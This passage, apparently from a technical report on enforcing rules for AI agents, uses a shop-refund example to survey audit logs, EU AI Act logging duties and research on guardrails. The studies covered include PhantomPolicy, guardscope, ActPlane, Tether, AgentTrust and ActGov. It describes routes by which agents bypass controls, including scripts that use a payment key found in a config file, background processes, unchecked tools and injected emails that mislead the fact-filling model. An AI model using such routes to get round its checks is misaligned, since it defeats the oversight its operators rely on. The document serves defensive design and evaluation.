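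  "final_outcome": "blocked_no_approver"
}
```

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the rules' exact text, so the auditor can confirm that an archived copy is the right one. The replay should give a total of $450, no approval and the verdict "escalate". If it gives anything else, either the log or the engine is faulty. A successful replay doesn't show that the facts were true, so the auditor also needs the history of the approvals database to check that no approval existed at 10:14.

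The shop can't assume that a product's standard logs contain all this. In *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, Kanno (2025) requested a $2,000 refund when the limit was $1,000. The decision record contained the verdict "DENY" and the reason that no policy had determined the decision. It didn't include the text or version of the rules, and the amount was in a separate log linked by a trace ID. Kanno was using a preview version, so AgentCore may record more now.

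The reason is unhelpful because requests are denied by default. If the limit is a condition inside a permit rule, a refund above it matches no rule, so there is no rule to name. In Jinno's test, a forbid rule blocked the message, and the error included that rule's name. The shop will therefore get better records from a general permit and a specific forbid, as in the Cedar version above.

A rule's ID doesn't identify which version of its text was applied. In one of AWS's examples, a developer changes a threshold from 0.7 to 0.65 and the rule keeps the same ID. Changes also take a few seconds to take effect, so the time of a decision may not be enough to tell which version produced it.

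By default, ACS's event records leave out prompts and tool arguments. This protects personal data, but the records alone are not enough for a replay, so the shop would have to store the snapshots separately and control who can read them.

### Replaying a decision that a model made

The less a decision depends on explicit rules, the less an auditor can reproduce:

| What decided | What to save | What a replay can establish |
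|---|---|---|
| A rule on database records | Rules and facts | The same verdict, and the rule behind it |
| A rule that uses a classifier's score | The same, plus the score and the text it was based on | The same verdict from the saved score |
| A classifier alone | Input, model version, score and threshold | That the score exceeded the threshold, but not which fact caused it |
| An LLM judge | Full prompt, model version, settings and answer | That the harness followed the answer |
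| A rule in the agent's prompt | The whole conversation, model version and settings | What the agent did |

If a provider has withdrawn the classifier version that produced a score, the auditor has to trust the saved number. An LLM judge may answer the same prompt differently the second time. Running it a hundred times would show roughly how often it allows such a refund, which helps evaluate the guardrail but doesn't explain the decision the customer is complaining about.

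A rule written in the prompt leaves the least evidence. If the agent correctly refuses call B, it may never propose a tool call, in which case the tool-call log has no record of the refusal and an auditor has to read the conversations to count such cases. If the agent wrongly pays the $450, the payment looks like any other in the log, as in the airline's logs.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists record-keeping among the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

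These duties do not apply yet because an amendment, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July, postponed them from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. The duties will apply to other high-risk systems starting in 2028.

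An agent that only handles refunds for a shop is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that decides which customers can buy on credit probably would. Even for a high-risk agent, Article 12 does not expressly require a log detailed enough to replay each decision. A company could plausibly comply by recording times, tool calls and verdicts but not the approval lookup, which is needed to replay call B.

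## PhantomPolicy and guardscope: facts and actions that the rules do not see

A rule engine can apply the refund rule correctly and still allow a forbidden refund if it lacks the approval record or if the payment takes a route that the engine doesn't check. Some policies are also hard to write as rules. Researchers have tested each problem, and some have proposed remedies.

### An onboarding folder with one restricted file

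*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example in which nobody means harm. A user asks a workplace agent to send everything in the onboarding folder to David Liu, a new engineer. The folder contains three files with ordinary names. One, the "Team Reference Sheet", is a staffing plan that HR has put there temporarily and that only HR staff and managers may read. The agent sends all three files. The company's systems record the restriction, but nothing the agent received mentions it.

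Their benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has 120 cases of this kind in email and file sharing, half of them forbidden and half permitted. The tools return ordinary business data without policy labels. Five models ran every case twice, once without the policy and once with its general rules in the prompt, and people reviewed all the runs:

| Model | Violations in 60 risky cases, no policy | Violations, policy in the prompt |
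|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 19 |
| All five | 286 of 300 (95.3%) | 122 of 300 (40.7%) |

The 95.3% is probably higher than a company would get, because the prompt also told the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions.

The improvement is harder to interpret. A prompt that limits HR documents to HR staff doesn't identify those documents. The models may have guessed from the content, or they may simply have refused more often. The results don't show which happened, because in the permitted cases Wu and Gong counted only violations and not refusals.

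### What Sentinel needs to know

Wu and Gong also built a checker called Sentinel, which has access to the missing facts. It keeps a graph of the company's contacts, documents, projects and groups, with labels such as who may read a document and whether a contact is still active. When the agent proposes to send something, Sentinel takes these steps:

1. It translates the call into a change to the graph, such as a link for data flowing from a file to a recipient. For an email, it adds a link from every file the agent has read in the session.
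2. It applies the change to a temporary copy of the graph.
3. It tests seven fixed conditions on the copy. One requires that HR documents go only to people with an HR role.
4. It blocks the call, asks for clarification or allows it.

On the runs without a policy, Sentinel blocked 267 of 304 violations and wrongly blocked 5 of 295 compliant runs. In 10 of the 37 violations it missed, Sentinel would have asked for clarification, but that helps little if the user doesn't know about the restriction either. A simple text filter that looked for dollar amounts and words such as "salary" caught only 40% of the violations.

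Sentinel had every relevant fact in this test because the researchers supplied a complete graph with the benchmark. They then removed some of the facts:

| Facts available | Violations caught |
|---|---|
| All | 100% |
| A random 90% of the graph's entries | 86.8% |
| A random 50% of the entries | 51.6% |
| All entries, without labels for the permitted audience | 90.0% |
| All entries, without labels for internal or external scope | 40.0% |

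The figure in the first row is higher than in the main test, apparently because this experiment used the 60 violations as designed rather than what the agents did. Removing one well-connected outside contact lowered the result by 23 percentage points.

A checker can reliably catch a violation only if it has all the facts needed to detect it. Even with better rules, the share of violations it reliably catches can't exceed the share for which it has those facts.

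Sentinel made no false blocks in this experiment, however many facts were missing, because it didn't block an action when it lacked the facts. With the opposite default, as in AgentCore, missing facts would cause false blocks instead of missed violations.

Wu and Gong reply that most of these facts already exist in staff directories and document systems, so collecting them is an engineering task. This is convincing for a list of current employees but less convincing for the Team Reference Sheet, because someone in HR has to label the file correctly before anyone shares the folder.

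### Call D without an approval record

In call D, the missing fact is whether a manager approved the $450, as the customer claims. A gate can normally look this up. But if managers approve refunds by phone and nobody writes it down, a rule, a classifier or a second LLM may be unable to distinguish a true claim from a false one. The shop can then only refuse both or pay both. Refusing is the safer default for $450, and it gives managers a reason to record their approvals.

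The record alone may not be enough either. Suppose it shows that Ana approved the refund, but she moved to another department last month and can no longer approve refunds. The gate needs the staff directory to detect this, and if nobody has updated the directory, the gate will accept her approval.

### Fifteen routes to an effect

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure which of an agent's actions a control checks. They list 15 routes by which an agent can affect the world, such as calls to tool servers, new processes, direct network connections, scheduled jobs and sub-agents. They compare these routes against eight control designs, from no control to one in the operating system's kernel, the core through which programs reach files and the network.

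Guardscope first analyses a control's source code and predicts which routes the control can check. It then replays 15 fixed actions through a real harness, without an LLM, so that every run is the same. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened. Guardscope compares this record with the control's own log and classifies each action as one that the control checked, one that bypassed the control, or one that something else prevented, such as a network block.

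These are the predictions for four of the designs, leaving out routes where the answer depends on the installation:

| Where the control is | Routes checked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Gateway in front of web-based tool servers | 1 |
| Gateway in front of all tool servers | 3 |
| Inside the harness | 5 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 |

Toyoda and colleagues class AgentSpec and FORGE with the engines that run inside the agent's process, which check 5 of the 15 routes. This slightly understates FORGE's coverage, because FORGE also checks some web requests. Five routes, including background processes that keep running after a tool call has finished, bypass every design outside the kernel.

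The experiments exercised only 4 of the 15 routes, so most of these predictions are untested. Controls placed in both the harness and a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting processes and reading credentials, took effect without any check. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls.

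Together, the two setups would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, so they complement each other well. A kernel-level control can't easily replace a gateway, because it works with file paths and network addresses and has no information about which tool the agent called or why.

An action counts as checked if it reaches the control, even if the control makes the wrong decision, so a gateway that allowed every refund would get a perfect coverage score.

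### Call E, and a payment with no tool call

If the general payment tool is behind the gateway, guardscope would count the $450 payment in call E as checked, even though the refund rule doesn't cover that tool. The shop could stop giving the agent a general payment tool instead of writing another rule.

A gateway can't stop an agent that finds the payment processor's key in a configuration file and sends the request from a script. *ZeroGate* (2026) recommends that operators test for such gaps by trying to reach the protected service directly with the agent's own credentials, then switching off the gate and confirming that no other process can still perform the protected operation. The shop can close this particular gap by storing the processor's key only in the checker.

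*Stop Means Stop* (2026) discusses a more ordinary mistake, in which a developer forgets to put the check around one tool. That tool then runs unchecked, without warning. The paper's remedy is to have the operating system force the tool's network traffic through the gate. This covers payments, but not changes to local files.

The agent must also be unable to change the checker, its rules or the records the checker relies on, because otherwise the agent could authorise its own actions.

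### Why a shell is harder to police than a refund tool

A rule can check the arguments of a typed tool such as `issue_refund` because their meanings are fixed. A shell lets the agent run any command, and the text of the command may not show what it will do. For example, `python close_ticket.py` might close a support ticket or pay out $450, depending on what is in the script.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using 38 rules from real software projects, such as running tests before committing code. For each rule, a coding agent produced two compliant runs and three violations: one in an ordinary tool call, one inside a script, and one hidden behind a file that looked harmless.

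Three kinds of check on tool calls (an LLM filter, text patterns and information-flow tracking) each detected 34% to 40% of the 114 violations, but almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane, which checks events in the kernel, detected 77%. It also mishandled 18 of the 76 compliant runs, nearly always because the LLM that translated the rules made them too broad.

Rules for coding agents also depend on facts that written policies often leave out. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 projects and found that only 26% of the policies that software could check named every command and path involved. For example, "Run the full test suite" can't become a rule until someone finds out which command runs the tests.

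### Tether: try the command, then decide

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a Google DeepMind system that doesn't try to predict a shell command's effects from its text. It works like this:

1. Tether runs the command in a temporary layer over the file system, so the real files don't change. A proxy holds any outgoing network request.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the kernel.
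3. It translates these into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
4. A policy engine written in Lean checks each abstract action.
5. If the engine allows them all, Tether keeps the file changes and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Each file has a label, for example Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. Let σ(*f*) be the label of file *f*. After a copy from *a* to *b*, σ(*b*) becomes the higher of σ(*a*) and the label of the folder that contains *b*. In a simplified version of the policy, an upload of *f* is allowed only if σ(*f*) = Public. Suppose that `servers.csv`, a company's inventory, is Sensitive:

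| Command | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | Public | Allow |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | Deny |

The two upload commands are identical, so no check on the text alone could allow one and deny the other.

Lean proofs cover the engine and the policy. One shows that a mandatory rule holds whatever other rules the author adds. Another shows that, under the test policy, data labelled Secret never enters the context of an agent that starts without any. The proofs cover abstract actions but not the translation of system calls into those actions. The researchers tested that translation with randomly generated scripts and an LLM attacker, and found gaps such as a failure to track hard links (second names for the same file). As they fixed the gaps, the attacker's success rate fell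 from 40% to zero over three versions.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks. They compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 5:

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The perfect score applies only to attacks whose actions Tether can model. The test excluded runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can only block outright. It also excluded attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as writing malicious code in a file the agent may edit. The researchers estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need an LLM to inspect their content. They refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so the false-block rate on new work could be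 higher.

Some false blocks occur because Tether treats every file a program opens as information the agent has learned. For example, a search of the whole disk opens secret files, so Tether restricts what the agent can do next, even if none of the files' text appears in the results.

Tether's labels describe files and network addresses, so it isn't well suited to enforcing the refund rule. But the shop could use it to keep the shell from contacting the payment processor. Payments would then have to go through a typed tool, where a rule can check the amount.

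### Are some threats beyond any rule?

*AgentTrust* argues that better rules can't solve the whole problem. It distinguishes lexical threats, which contain recognisably dangerous text, from semantic threats, which look the same as harmless actions. An engineer might run `kubectl get secret` to read a stored password while fixing a fault, and a thief might run the same command. Any function of the command's text must give the same answer for both, so the paper concludes that rules can't decide such cases and an LLM judge has to.

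The evidence is a test on 189 actions. The system began with 170 rules, and the researcher then added a set for cloud services, Kubernetes (a system for running programs across many machines) and automated software builds. This table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in six of the eight categories:

| Category | Original rules | With added rules | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
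| Cloud permissions and secrets | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Network traffic | 52 | 65 | 83 |
| Software builds | 36 | 48 | 96 |
| Software packages | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Monitoring and hard harmless cases | 59 | 59 | 78 |
| Databases | 29 | 29 | 86 |
| All eight | 48 | 56 | 85 |

The paper emphasises that three semantic categories didn't improve. But it also labels network traffic and software builds as semantic, and those rose by 13 and 12 points. The added rules were not mainly about at least two of the unchanged categories, databases and packages, so the result is weak evidence about what good database rules could achieve.

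The logical argument applies equally to the judge, which is a bigger problem. An LLM that receives two identical inputs has no basis for treating one as theft and the other as repair work. If the judge gets 86% of the database cases right, most of those inputs must contain some difference it can use to tell them apart.

The argument holds for rules that match text, the kind *AgentTrust* tested. But a rule can also use facts that aren't in the command, as Tether does when it allows an upload and later denies the same one. Many of the paper's pairs differ in such facts, including where the data goes and whether a query copies a whole table to an outside program.

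Still, the judge handled unfamiliar actions far better than the rules did, and developers can't write a rule for every action in advance. Some distinctions also depend on an action's purpose. A company could require an open support ticket before anyone reads a stored password, so that a database lookup could partly check the purpose.

Tiffany and colleagues let a Sapien policy consult an LLM for judgements that code can't make, such as whether an email is an honest summary. The policy's other conditions still apply, so the email can't go to a forbidden recipient even if the LLM's judgement is wrong.

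### ActGov: the model supplies facts and the rules decide

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this division of labour more widely. Before a tool call runs, ActGov describes it with a set of records, each with a short list of possible values. Code fills in the records it can read from structured data, such as whether the task permits this tool. An LLM fills in those that require interpretation, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted email. Fixed rules then allow or deny the call.

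Because the number of possible records is finite, a program called Z3 can check the rules before deployment. For each security requirement, it searches for a combination of values *r* such that

the rules allow *r*, and the requirement forbids *r*.

If no such combination exists, the rules satisfy the requirement for every possible record.

The researchers tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents often have to follow legitimate instructions that they find along the way. These are the results for two of the four models, without ActGov and then with it:

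| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8% → 75.5% | 6.1% → 0% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-flash | 85.7% → 71.4% | 6.9% → 0% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% → 60.0% | 8.6% → 0.7% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% → 66.7% | 4.6% → 0.4% |

ActGov stops nearly all the attacks, though few succeeded without it. In three of these four cases, the agent completes noticeably fewer tasks with ActGov. The rules also transfer badly. DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10% of the AgentDyn tasks under rules developed on AgentDojo.

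The LLM can no longer misapply the rules, but, as in GuardAgent, it can still get the facts wrong. Suppose an email containing an attacker's account number tricks the LLM into recording that the user supplied it. The rules will then allow the payment. Z3 can't prevent this because it checks only the rules. If the LLM wrongly records an untrusted account as supplied by the user in 2% of forbidden payments, and no other rule stops them, the miss rate is 2% even with perfect rules.

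The more such records a decision depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If each of five records has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 9.6%. Some of these errors would cause false blocks, and some would make no difference.

Zhang and colleagues' main results measure attacks and completed tasks, not how often the LLM fills in a record correctly. Also, the injected text in the benchmarks is meant to mislead the agent, but an attacker who knew about ActGov would try to mislead the LLM that fills in the records.

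Other systems have the same weak point. *VEPA* (2026) describes a guardrail that applies deterministic rules to records produced by a neural network, which may make errors. Sankar and colleagues note that LeanGuard's guarantee doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record that the customer has consented.

Moving the error into the facts makes it easier to find. A shop can label a few hundred calls by hand and measure how often the LLM identifies an argument's source correctly, and an auditor can compare each logged record with the conversation.

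For call D, code should fill in the approval record from the database, leaving the LLM only the facts that no database contains.
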